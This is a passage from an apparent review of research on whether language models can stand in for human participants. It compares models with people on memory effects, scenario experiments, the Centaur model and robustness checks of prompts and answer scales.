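Wang and colleagues also showed GPT-5.4 the complete answers of five human participants. When the answers came from the same task, the model's scores became more humanlike than under any of the three prompts. Answers from a different task left its scores about the same as with the plain prompt, although both tasks tested working memory. So a researcher needs human data from the task she wants to simulate. The five people also belonged to the group whose scores the model was supposed to match, so it may have improved partly by imitating their answers.

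Another approach is to overload the model with similar material. In people, this produces the fan effect, in which the more facts a person has learned about something, the harder it is to recognize any one of them. If someone learns that the doctor is in the park, the library and the bank, the doctor has a fan of three. Cao and colleagues invented names for objects and places, combined them into 980 pairs and varied the fan from 1 to 20. They tested GPT-4.1 on these pairs and on 980 new combinations of the same names, and repeated the experiment five times with new names.

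GPT-4.1 recognized 97% of the studied pairs at a fan of 1 and 99% at a fan of 20. But it also accepted more of the new combinations as the fan grew, from 17% to 53%. In a 1983 experiment by Reder and Ross, people's false acceptances rose from 9% at a fan of 1 to 22% at a fan of 4, and their recognition of studied facts showed no consistent decline either. GPT-4.1's rise in false acceptances is the most humanlike error in the study, and it is hard to explain by contamination because the names were new.

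GPT-4.1 answered all the test questions in one long conversation, and its false acceptance rate rose from 13% near the beginning to 65% near the end. The fan levels were mixed at random, so the growing input can't explain the fan effect, but it probably raised the overall error rate. Restarting the conversation after every question would produce different numbers.

One of the declines that Cao and colleagues report differs from human memory. Their models recognized fewer facts when the list was longer, whereas people, as the article itself explains, show little or no effect of list length in well-controlled recognition tests. The article's summary counts the decline as a similarity with people, but that comparison is with human recall.

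How much material it takes to overload a model varies widely. Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Meaning*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, with growing numbers of similar items in its input. They describe its retrieval as nearly perfect with fewer than 100 competing items and close to zero with more than 200. Their fitted curve,

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{0.03(n-120)}},$$

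is less abrupt. It gives about 65% correct with 100 competing items and 8% with 200. GPT-4.1 coped with far more material, although its test only required recognition. Each model therefore needs its own calibration against people, and a new version may need a new one.

A third method is to take the material away and leave the model with imperfect notes. Zou (2026), in *Can an LLM dream?*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long. Every night, Claude rewrote its notes and lost access to the day's transcript. The notes could hold 19,500 tokens after the first night and 117,000 after the tenth, limits based on how much people recall of their days. At the end, Claude correctly answered 76% of questions about the conversations, compared with 14% when its memory kept only the latest messages that fit.

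The size limit followed a human forgetting curve, but Claude's memory did not. It answered between 59% and 89% of the questions correctly, with no downward trend as the nights passed, whereas a person would normally remember less about the first day than about the last. Limiting how much a model can store doesn't by itself make older memories weaker.

Zou also altered parts of the transcript before the nightly rewrite. Replacing details in 40% of the messages with plausible wrong ones lowered the final score from 76% to 60%. Replacing or mixing 40% of the messages with text from *Moby-Dick* did not lower the score on average, because Claude recognized the foreign text and left it out of its notes. For questions whose answers appeared in several messages, at least one of them intact, false details in the other messages lowered Claude's accuracy from 75% to 40%. This resembles the misinformation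 effect, in which people adopt a wrong detail they hear after an event. Putting wrong details in the notes is therefore a practical way to give a simulated participant false memories, but the researcher has to decide in advance what those memories will be.

### Do models falsely remember related words?

DRM lists produce false memories without presenting any wrong information. Cao and colleagues conclude that language models are also susceptible to this effect, but later studies found no sign of it. All the results below come from recognition tests.

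| Tested | Where the list was at the test | Critical words accepted |
|---|---|---|
| People (Roediger and McDermott) | in memory | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 (Cao and colleagues) | in the input | 11% |
| Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B (Cao and colleagues) | in the input | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Barman and colleagues) | in the input | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Zou) | in the input, then in its notes | 0% |
| Search by embeddings (Barman and colleagues) | stored as vectors | 58% |

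The studies differ more in how they describe their results than in the results themselves. GPT-4.1 accepted 11.4% of the critical words and 5.3% of the other words that were not on the lists. The difference is 6 percentage points, compared with 82 for the people in Roediger and McDermott's experiment. GPT-4.1 was given eight lists, so 11.4% is about one critical word per test. Cao and colleagues may have found a weak version of the human effect, but a psychologist who used GPT-4.1 to plan a DRM experiment would expect almost no false memories.

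The "near-perfect recall" that the same article reports is the share of studied words that the model accepted in the recognition test, so it doesn't measure free recall either. Roediger and McDermott's students also produced critical words in free recall, and the recognition results can't show whether a model would do that.

The table doesn't show that larger models resist the illusion better. Three of the smallest models accepted no critical words, and neither did Claude Opus 5.5, one of the most capable. The only model that accepted any is somewhere in between. The studies also used different word lists and prompts. Cao and colleagues used the classic lists and told the model to act as a participant in a memory experiment. In a pilot, Claude had named the missing words of the classic lists, so Zou wrote new lists from association norms and presented them in ordinary conversation without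 announcing a test. To find out whether size matters, researchers would have to give the same new lists and the same prompt to several sizes of one model.

They could also use a more sensitive measure. For a test word $q$, Cao and colleagues define the model's evidence as

$$a(q)=\log\frac{P(\text{old}\mid q)}{P(\text{new}\mid q)},$$

where the probabilities are those the model assigns to the two answers. The model accepts the word if $a(q)$ is above zero. A model might give the critical word a score of −2 and an unrelated word a score of −9. It would reject both, and its false-memory rate would be zero, although the related word came much closer to being accepted. Cao and colleagues used this measure for the fan effect. Applied to DRM lists, it could show whether models have a weak version of the human tendency that never reaches their answers.

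The embedding system in the last row works differently. It stores each studied word as a vector and compares a test word with the stored vectors, without any language model checking the list. Barman and colleagues explain why such a system should produce false memories. Suppose it gives a word with vector $v$ the score $w\cdot v$ and accepts the word if the score is at least $\tau$. If the vector $v_c$ of the critical word is a weighted average of the studied words' vectors, with weights $a_i$ that add up to 1, then

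$$w\cdot v_c=\sum_i a_i\,(w\cdot v_i)\ge\sum_i a_i\,\tau=\tau$$

whenever all the studied words are accepted. No threshold can then accept every studied word and reject the critical one. The False Memory Generator described earlier relies on the same geometry when it picks the word closest to the center of a list.

Real critical words are only approximately averages of the studied ones, so the proof also requires the approximation error to be small compared with the margin by which the studied words pass. The system rejected 42% of the critical words, so the test can't have met all the proof's conditions. The system's error rate also depends on the threshold, which Barman and colleagues set so that the system accepted no unrelated words. A second system, which combined embeddings with a network of links between items, accepted 21% of the critical words.

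An embedding search may therefore be a better starting point for simulating DRM errors than a language model that can read the list. But a researcher can raise or lower the search's error rate by moving the threshold, so matching the average human error rate proves little. Predicting which lists lead people to make the most errors would be more convincing, and published norms for the lists make this easy to check.

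### The serial position curve

Older models did show one human pattern. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (Janik, 2023) tested GPT-J, a model with about six billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. The input listed up to 20 facts such as "Paul has a guitar", followed by some filler and the beginning of one of the facts. Janik counted the answer as correct if the right noun was more probable than any other noun. GPT-J did best on facts from the beginning and end of the list, so its accuracy followed the same U-shaped curve as people's.

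GPT-J's forgetting also looked human in another way. Repeating "Humpty Dumpty" between the facts and the question lowered its accuracy slowly, but adding ten other facts lowered it much more. The drop was largest when the new facts were about the same people, and the advantage for facts at the end of the list then disappeared. Janik argued that these patterns came from the human writing the model was trained on rather than from its architecture.

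Newer models remember such short lists too well to show a curve. GPT-4.1 recognized every word at every position of Cao and colleagues' 12-word lists. In Zou's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 recalled 93% to 100% of an ordered list, and it missed items only in runs where false details had replaced parts of the transcript. When a model scores perfectly at every position, researchers can't tell whether some positions are easier than others. Position effects may return in very long inputs, where models tend to make less use of the middle, but those effects are a poor basis for estimating what people forget from the middle of a 15-word list.

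### Asking a model what people will remember

A model can judge that people will forget a sentence without forgetting it itself. In *Towards a Psychology of Machines* (2024), Huff and Ulakci tested this with 45 garden-path sentences, which readers misinterpret at first, such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house." This sentence follows either a fitting sentence ("Bill has chronic alcoholism") or an unfitting one ("Bill likes to play golf").

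The researchers had language models rate how memorable the garden-path sentence was and compared the ratings with people's memory for it. When the context didn't fit, a closer relation between the two sentences went along with higher ratings and better memory. In fitting contexts, it made little further difference to either.

A judgment of learning is a person's prediction, made while studying, of whether she will remember an item. In *Judgment of Learning*, Huff and Ulakci (2024) later gave the same sentences to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and collected 100 ratings per sentence and context. Seventy-eight people each read 22 of the sentences in context, rated how memorable each one was from 1 to 10, and then took a recognition test with 22 studied and 22 new sentences.

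This analysis tested whether ratings predicted memory for single sentences within each context, and people's ratings did. The slope relating their ratings to recognition was 0.167 in fitting contexts (95% confidence interval 0.018 to 0.316) and 0.104 in unfitting contexts. The models' slopes were between 0.013 and 0.045, and none differed significantly from zero.

The two results are compatible, because a model can know that a related context helps memory without knowing which sentences are memorable. Suppose that ratings average 7 in fitting contexts and 5 in unfitting ones, and that people recognize 85% and 75% of the sentences. Within each context, ratings vary with a standard deviation of 1 point and recognition with one of 10 percentage points, but the two are unrelated. The correlation across all sentences is then

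$$r=\frac{1\times5}{\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{5^2+10^2}}\approx0.32,$$

where 1 and 5 are half the differences between the contexts. The ratings would correctly predict that fitting contexts help, and they would be useless for choosing between two sentences in the same kind of context.

Huff and Ulakci's data don't support their claim that predicting single items is a uniquely human ability. In fitting contexts, GPT-4o's slope was 0.045, with a confidence interval from −0.159 to 0.248, which included the human slope. If the two slope estimates are roughly independent, they differ by about one standard error. The models may have been worse than people, but the experiment was too imprecise to show it.

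Part of the imprecision comes from the memory data. There were 44 sentences, each used in two contexts, and each of the 78 people studied 22 sentences, so about 20 people saw each sentence in a given context. If 80% of them recognized it, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. Even a model that predicted each sentence's true memorability exactly would have looked mediocre against such noisy results.

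People also had the advantage of predicting their own memory. Each person made her prediction seconds after reading the sentence, and knew whether it had confused her or her attention had wandered. The model could only judge how memorable the sentence was for people in general. A fairer comparison would have one group of people rate the sentences and another take the memory test. If the first group predicted the second group's results better than the model did, their advantage would have to come from knowing which sentences are memorable.

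All three models are now out of date, and a current one may do better. Some item-level prediction is possible, since the similarity scores of Georgiou and colleagues predicted which clauses of a story people recalled. A researcher using a model's ratings should test them item by item, on items of the same type and within one condition. If the test only compares easy and hard conditions, a good result may just mean that the ratings distinguish between the conditions.

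Researchers can also combine the two procedures by giving the model the test and using its scores to predict which material people will remember. Wang and colleagues tried this with ten invented biographies, each in four versions: one in simple language, one in more difficult language, one that repeated the important facts, and one that added irrelevant facts. One hundred people each read one version and then answered ten questions from memory.

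Under the plain prompt, the leading models answered nearly every question correctly whichever version they had read, so their scores didn't distinguish easy texts from hard ones. The best result came from the old Llama 3 8B working from notes. Given two texts, it picked the one people remembered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the other models gained less from the notes.

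The 65% probably understates what the method can do, because 100 readers across 40 texts meant only two or three per text. One reader with a poor memory could make an easy text look hard, and even a perfect prediction would often have counted as wrong. Before testing a model on this task, a researcher should check how well one group of readers predicts another, since no model is likely to do much better than that.

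## Simulating participants in questionnaires and scenario experiments

A perfect memory matters less when participants only have to give an opinion or make a choice. In a scenario experiment, people read a short description of a situation and say what they think of it or what they would do. The researcher changes a detail between groups. People can usually look back at the text while they answer, so a model's memory gives it little advantage. The largest tests of simulated participants have used experiments of this kind.

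### One experiment, step by step

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) simulated an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political news headlines from 0 to 10. The 278 people in the control group saw no credibility labels, while the other 244 saw each headline with an AI-generated label such as "Inaccurate" or "Somewhat Accurate". The researchers simulated the ratings with GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. Each prompt described the person, quoted the headline, included the label if the person had seen one, and asked for a single whole number.

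The materials in the prompt should match what people saw. Hoq and Weninger left out their own notes on each headline's political leaning because participants hadn't seen them. Participants also saw random numbers of likes, shares and comments, but the prompt template has no place for these. Omitting them shouldn't favor either condition, but it removes something that may have made people's ratings vary.

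Researchers also have to choose whether to give simulated participants personas. Without them, every simulated participant in a condition gets the same prompt, and the answers differ only because the model's word choice is partly random. In *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, Wong and Maier simulated studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated earlier psychology experiments. Personas made the variance of the answers 2.4 times as large. The simulations matched the project's results in direction and statistical significance in 6 of 16 studies with personas (37.5%) and 1 of 13 without (7.7%). With so few studies, the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

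Some researchers base each persona on an interview with a real person. According to *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each, and the resulting simulations reproduced their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people did themselves two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, the simulations got 68% right. In *Large Language Models as simulative agents for neurodivergent adult psychometric profiles* (Chiappone, Marocco and Milano, 2026), GPT-4o and Qwen3 filled in four questionnaires on autism and attention disorders for 26 adults who had been interviewed. Both models did better than random answers, but that is a weak test. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes another study in which such "digital twins" failed to reproduce the views of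 the people they were modeled on. An experiment with two conditions doesn't need accurate copies of individuals, though, as long as the average difference between the groups is right.

Each simulated participant should get a new conversation. Otherwise the model's input includes earlier participants' answers, and if both conditions appear in the same conversation, the model may infer what the researcher is comparing. Within one participant's conversation, earlier answers can influence later ones, as they do in people. Hoq and Weninger used a separate prompt for each rating. That rules out order effects but also removes personal habits not included in the participant's description, such as rating everything low. *MacBehaviour* (Duan, Li and Cai, 2024) provides free software that presents the materials to a model and records its answers.

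Temperature affects how much a model's answers vary, and therefore the standardized effect size, which is often calculated as the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. If a label raises ratings by 0.3 points, the effect size is 0.1 when people's ratings have a standard deviation of 3, but 0.3 when a model's ratings have a standard deviation of 1. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025), which simulated 14 of the Many Labs 2 studies, found that low temperatures left almost no variation and led to overestimated effects, while high temperatures produced more unusable answers. Hoq and Weninger chose a temperature of 0, which makes the results easier to repeat. But two simulated participants with the same description then give the same rating to the same headline, so they don't count as two independent people.

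Researchers assign people to conditions at random because the groups might otherwise differ in unknown ways. With a model, they can also run each persona once in each condition, since the second conversation contains no trace of the first. Differences between personas then cancel out, which makes the estimate more precise, though no closer to the human result if the model is wrong about people. The analysis also has to treat each persona's two answers as a pair. Hoq and Weninger instead kept each simulated participant in the condition of the person it was based on, so they could run the same analysis on both sets of data. This design is better for trying out a planned analysis.

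### One human result and three simulated ones

The labels slightly raised people's ratings, and all three models would pass a test that checked only whether the effect was significant and in the right direction. In the human data, the labels accounted for about 0.3% of the variation that the rest of the statistical model left unexplained. The figure was 0.2% for GPT-5.2, 0.1% for Gemma and 16.8% for Llama. This measure, like the standardized effect size, is inflated when ratings vary little for other reasons, which may explain part of Llama's figure.

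A comparison in rating points avoids that problem. People rated headlines that favored their own political side 0.50 points higher than headlines that favored the other side. The difference was 0.43 points for GPT-5.2, 0.18 for Gemma and practically zero for Llama.

Hoq and Weninger also calculated how much the ratings changed for each of the 63 combinations of headline, political group and label. The models' changes correlated with people's at 0.86 for GPT-5.2, 0.85 for Gemma and 0.72 for Llama. Gemma did about as well as GPT-5.2 on this measure, although its changes were smaller than people's. GPT-5.2 came close to people on all three comparisons, but this is a single experiment on a familiar topic.

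### Forecasting the result and training on human data

A researcher can describe a whole experiment to a model and ask it to predict the average result, instead of simulating hundreds of participants. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, did this for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the actual effect sizes at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. The same approach works for some questionnaires. According to TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions*, GPT-4 predicted the overall pattern of people's answers before anyone had responded.

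A forecast takes less computation than a simulation, and the model can use whatever it has learned about similar research. But a forecast gives the researcher no individual answers, so she can't use it to find out whether a question is confusing or whether her analysis works. She also has to tell the model which comparison she is interested in, and it may then predict that her hypothesis is right.

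A third option is to train the model on people's answers first. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, collected 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 people in 210 experiments. After fine-tuning on these data, a model with 14 billion parameters matched the distribution of people's answers 13.2% better than GPT-4o, which had no such training. Fine-tuning also helped with experiments that were not in the training data. This is encouraging for new experiments that resemble the old ones, but a researcher can't easily tell whether hers does.

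### A replication of 156 published experiments

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024; final figures from 2025) is the broadest test of ordinary models on scenarios. It covers 156 experiments from psychology and management journals, run with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, these included nearly 700 tests of main effects and more than 160 of interactions. A main effect is the overall difference between conditions, while an interaction means that this difference depends on something else, for example when an apology helps a new employee more than an experienced one.

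| | Result, depending on the model |
|---|---|
| Main effects replicated | 73–81% |
| Interactions replicated | 46–63% |
| Size of effects | about 2–3 times the human size |
| Significant results where the original found none | 68–83% |

The sizes in the table are Fisher z values, which are rescaled correlations:

$$z=\frac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

An original correlation of 0.20 has a z of about 0.20. If a simulation multiplies that z by 2.5, the correlation becomes 0.47, so a relationship that is weak in people looks strong in the simulation.

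Li, who led the team, attributes the inflation to people being distracted and differing from each other, while a model stays essentially the same each time researchers call it. Differences within groups are then smaller and differences between groups larger. If the smaller differences within groups were the only cause, the raw averages could still be right, so researchers should report the difference in rating points as well as the standardized effect.

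The last row of the table is the most worrying for anyone who wants to know whether an effect exists. Suppose a simulation gives a significant result for 80% of the effects that people show and for 75% of those they don't. A researcher who starts out thinking that her effect has a 50% chance of being real should raise this after a significant simulated result to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.80}{0.5\times0.80+0.5\times0.75}\approx52\%.$$

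The simulation gives the researcher almost no evidence about whether the effect exists, though it may still indicate which direction the effect would take. The evidence could be a little better than this, since some of the original studies may have missed real effects.

The models also did worse on experiments about race, gender and ethics. According to the Tsinghua University team, they tended to choose ethically safe answers even when told to ignore social norms. The 73–81% is therefore an average over easy and hard topics. The team adapted the materials, adding explanations where a model failed to account for something people take for granted. This may have improved the match, but a researcher with a new experiment has no human results to use in working out which explanations are needed.

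### Why a high correlation is not enough

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, tested whether GPT-4 could tell large effects from small ones. Their archive holds 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 answer as a range of Americans would, then compared the simulated answers between conditions.

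The predicted effects correlated strongly with the actual ones and were about as accurate as combined human forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues with nearly the same number of effects, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation stayed high for studies not yet published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 can't simply have remembered the results. Several open models also did well. But the predicted effects were too large, by a factor of about two according to a commentary by Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology.

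As with the scoring of recalls, a correlation doesn't register such an error. If every prediction were exactly twice too high, the researcher could simply halve them all. With a correlation $r$ below 1, even the best correction of this kind leaves errors with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_{\text{error}}=\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the human effects across experiments. For $r=0.85$ this is $0.53\,\sigma$. If the effects vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, the typical error is still about 2 points. A corrected prediction of 3 points then means that the human result will probably lie somewhere between −1 and 7, so the researcher can't even be sure of its direction. Some of this uncertainty comes from sampling error in the human results, but that doesn't make the prediction any more precise.

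Predictions like these are better suited to ranking. If predicted and actual effects are roughly normally distributed, the model picks the larger of two randomly chosen effects with a probability of

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi},$$

which is 82% for $r=0.85$. The figure is lower when the candidates are alike. If the predictions for a set of similar experiments vary only half as much as those in the whole archive, the formula given earlier for words from a narrow range reduces the correlation to 0.63, and the model picks the larger effect 72% of the time. A researcher choosing between two wordings of one scenario is in this position.

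This may be one reason GPT-4 did worse on a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy tests many ways of changing the same behavior or attitude, so its effects are probably more alike than those of unrelated experiments. Expert forecasters did about as well as GPT-4 on this archive. Bickley notes that in the study as a whole, averaging the model's predictions with human ones worked better than using either alone.

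### Ten newer models and 45 hypotheses

Survey experiments about messages and opinions may suit language models unusually well. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, chose more varied tasks. They rebuilt 12 published studies of judgment, social behavior and games played for money, and tested 45 hypotheses that later human research supports. They used ten models:

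- Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, which are commercial
- DeepSeek V3.2, Gemma 4 26B, Mistral Nemo, Qwen3 Next 80B and two sizes of GPT-OSS, which are open

To score agreement on whether an effect exists, Liu and colleagues first calculate the probability that it does, given the human data ($\pi_h$) and given the simulated data ($\pi_a$). In the simplest case, the score is the probability that both sets of data lead to the same conclusion:

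$$\text{PAS}=\pi_h\pi_a+(1-\pi_h)(1-\pi_a).$$

If the human data make an effect 95% likely, the score is 0.86 when the simulated data make it 90% likely and 0.14 when they make it 10% likely. A fuller version also separates positive from negative effects, so two strong results in opposite directions get a low score.

The best combination of model and persona, GPT-5 Nano with a detailed life story for each participant, averaged 0.59. Few individual scores were close to such an average. A quarter were above 0.9 and nearly a third were below 0.1, so a simulation often got an effect clearly right or clearly wrong. When people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or an opposite one. Of the simulated effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect.

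Overestimates were more common, but GPT-5 Nano also underestimated some effects, so halving the predictions would not solve this. In one study, students rated their peers as 1.71 points more comfortable with campus drinking than themselves, while the typical simulated difference was 0.63 points. On a second score, which measures agreement in size, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. No combination scored above 0.29.

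The models failed to reproduce some famous effects. People tend to prefer a sure option when a choice is described in terms of gains, and a gamble when the same choice is described in terms of losses. The models often preferred the sure option both times. They had very likely seen the original study in training, so contamination doesn't guarantee a good match.

Telling a model to act as a human participant improved agreement for 15 hypotheses and reduced it for another 15. Adding demographic details to that instruction raised the average score by 0.034. Adding life stories made no difference on average, again because gains on some hypotheses offset losses on others. A persona that works for one experiment therefore can't be relied on to work for another.

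These results look much worse than the 73–81% in the replication of 156 experiments, probably in part because of the choice of tasks. Without a persona, seven of the ten models scored lowest on the games, in which people decide how much to offer or trust a stranger. Most of the ten are also small or low-cost models, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better. The evidence on whether size helps is mixed. GPT-5.2 was clearly the best of the three models in the headline experiment, but *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* found no substantial difference between GPT-4o and smaller open models.

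### Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes Centaur, the best-known attempt to improve simulated participants through training. The researchers transcribed 160 experiments into plain text, including all of the more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 participants. Most of the experiments are about learning and decision-making, such as choosing repeatedly between two slot machines, and a few are memory tasks. The researchers then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened before it. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained only added ones, equal to 0.15% of the model's size.

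To test Centaur, they measured how much probability it gave to the choices people actually made. The table gives each result as the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all choices. A value of 0.44, for instance, means a typical probability of $e^{-0.44}$, or 64%.

| Choices to predict | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in experiments used for training | 64% | 56% | 57% |
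| A known task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | – |

The cognitive models are formulas that psychologists developed for particular tasks. Centaur beat them in all but one of the experiments used for training. The comparison on the task with three slot machines is less impressive than it looks, because the cognitive model scored barely above the 33% expected from guessing.

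Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to try out experiments before testing people, for example to find the design with the largest effect or to estimate how many participants a study needs. They acknowledge that the data come mostly from Western, educated populations and contain little information about individual differences.

### The dispute over Centaur

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. Suppose someone plays slot machines for 100 rounds and switches machines only once. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is wrong only once. But if we use the same rule to generate the choices, it never switches.

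Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a similar problem in Centaur. In their version of the game, one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swapped after 50 rounds. When Centaur played on its own, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the machine that had started out better until the end. Llama without the extra training predicted choices less well but adapted more like a normal learner. The comparison data came from a standard learning formula rather than from people, so the other two tests are stronger evidence.

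One of them used a task that Binz and colleagues had also simulated, in which people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have only one. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play on its own, it earned about as much as people (54.1 points, compared with 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce the effect of the number of choices left. Both findings can be true, because a model can match people's average score and still miss the difference between conditions, which is usually what a researcher planning an experiment wants to measure. In the third test, a card-sorting task that was not in the training data, Centaur made many more errors than people and predicted their choices less well than a model built for the task.

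Another criticism is that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the answers instead of understanding the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, reached this conclusion after removing the instructions from the four tasks on which Centaur had done best, leaving only the record of earlier choices and results. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did, and did so again when new instructions told it always to answer "J".

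That conclusion is stronger than their evidence. Centaur predicted significantly better with the original instructions, so it must have used them to some extent. The record of earlier choices also showed people ignoring the order to answer "J", so relying on it was a reasonable way to predict what they would do next. The result is still a problem for simulation, because a model that relies mostly on earlier choices may fail to predict the effect of changing the instructions. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) also found that Centaur's answers diverged from people's after small changes in wording that altered the meaning.

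Other critics deny that Centaur is a step toward a theory of the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that successful prediction is not explanation and that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human cognition. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* reports that the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues got it to recall up to 256 digits. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a path toward a model of behavior without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with enough regularity. These objections matter less to someone who only wants to try out an experiment. Namazova and colleagues point out that a simulator can be useful without explaining anything if its behavior is realistic.

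Binz and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism by running Centaur on its own in three tasks, and Binz advised Namazova's team on how to evaluate the model. For its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Live Science asked the Centaur team about a later critique but had received no reply by the time of publication.

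## Finding errors in simulated answers

A researcher planning a new experiment has no human results to compare with her simulated ones. She can still check the simulated answers for known faults, usually by changing the prompt and seeing whether the answers change as they should. Failing such a check is a good reason not to rely on the answers, though they may still be wrong if they pass.

### Changes in meaning that models miss

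The conditions of a scenario experiment often differ by only a few words, so the model's answers have to reflect what those words change. Schröder and colleagues tested this by rewriting 30 of the 464 moral scenarios from Dillion and colleagues' study so that the wording stayed similar but the meaning changed. In one scenario, someone cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", which they changed to "to shave him".

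They recruited 400 people in the United States and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models received the same instructions, including a warning that some behaviors would seem bizarre but were not errors, and a few example ratings. Each model answered ten times. The GPT-4 in the table is a small version of that model.

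| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 70B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people, original scenarios | – | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | – | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Average change in rating after rewording | 2.20 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 1.25 |

People's average rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4's barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) and disapproved of one to release rightfully convicted prisoners (−1.35). GPT-4 rated the two campaigns almost equally, at 3.86 and 3.81.

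The drop in the correlations somewhat exaggerates the problem. People's average ratings of the original scenarios were all at least about 2 points from neutral, so a model could get a correlation near 1 just by telling good deeds from bad ones. Many of the reworded scenarios had averages closer to neutral, where agreement is harder. The average change in rating is better evidence, and even Centaur's ratings changed only 57% as much as people's.

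Some people may also have missed changes in wording. Participants rated helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection" 1.76 on average, but their ratings varied widely, perhaps because some of them misread "into" as "across". A good simulation would reproduce such misreadings.

All four models are out of date, but the check is easy to repeat with a current one. A researcher can take a few of her own scenarios, reverse the meaning of each with a small change, and see whether the model's ratings change accordingly. If the reversal is obvious enough, she doesn't need human data to know which way the ratings should move. However, a model that passes this check may still respond too strongly or too weakly to the subtler difference she wants to study.

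### Changes in form that shouldn't matter

Models can also react to details that people would ignore. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gave models questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, in 6 to 20 wordings each. The answers sometimes depended on whether "God" was capitalized or whether "organisation" was spelled with an *s* or a *z*. The models also chose "somewhat important" more readily than "moderately important", though the two mean about the same thing.

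*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier research in which models' survey answers depended strongly on the order and labels of the answer options. When those researchers corrected for this, the answers moved toward an even spread over all the options. Some of what looks like a model's opinion may therefore be a preference for a certain letter or position. How the answer is read out can also matter, because the probabilities a model assigns to the options often don't match the answer it writes. Anyone who calculates ratings from these probabilities should compare them with written answers on a sample of items.

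To check for such effects, the researcher can reverse the options, replace numbers with letters, or add or remove a middle option. *QSTN* (2025) describes a program that does all of this automatically. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, showed models every rating scale twice, keeping the numbers but reversing the labels the second time. Some of these changes, such as removing a middle option, also affect people's answers, so a shift in the model's answers is an error only if people's answers would have stayed the same.

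In an experiment, the difference between conditions matters more than the ratings. Suppose a model's ratings average 4.2 in one condition and 3.8 in the other. When the scale is reversed and the numbers are converted back, the averages are 3.6 and 3.2. Reversing the scale lowers both averages by 0.6 points, but the difference between conditions is still 0.4. If the reversed scale had given 3.4 and 3.6, the effect would have changed direction, and the researcher couldn't trust either version.

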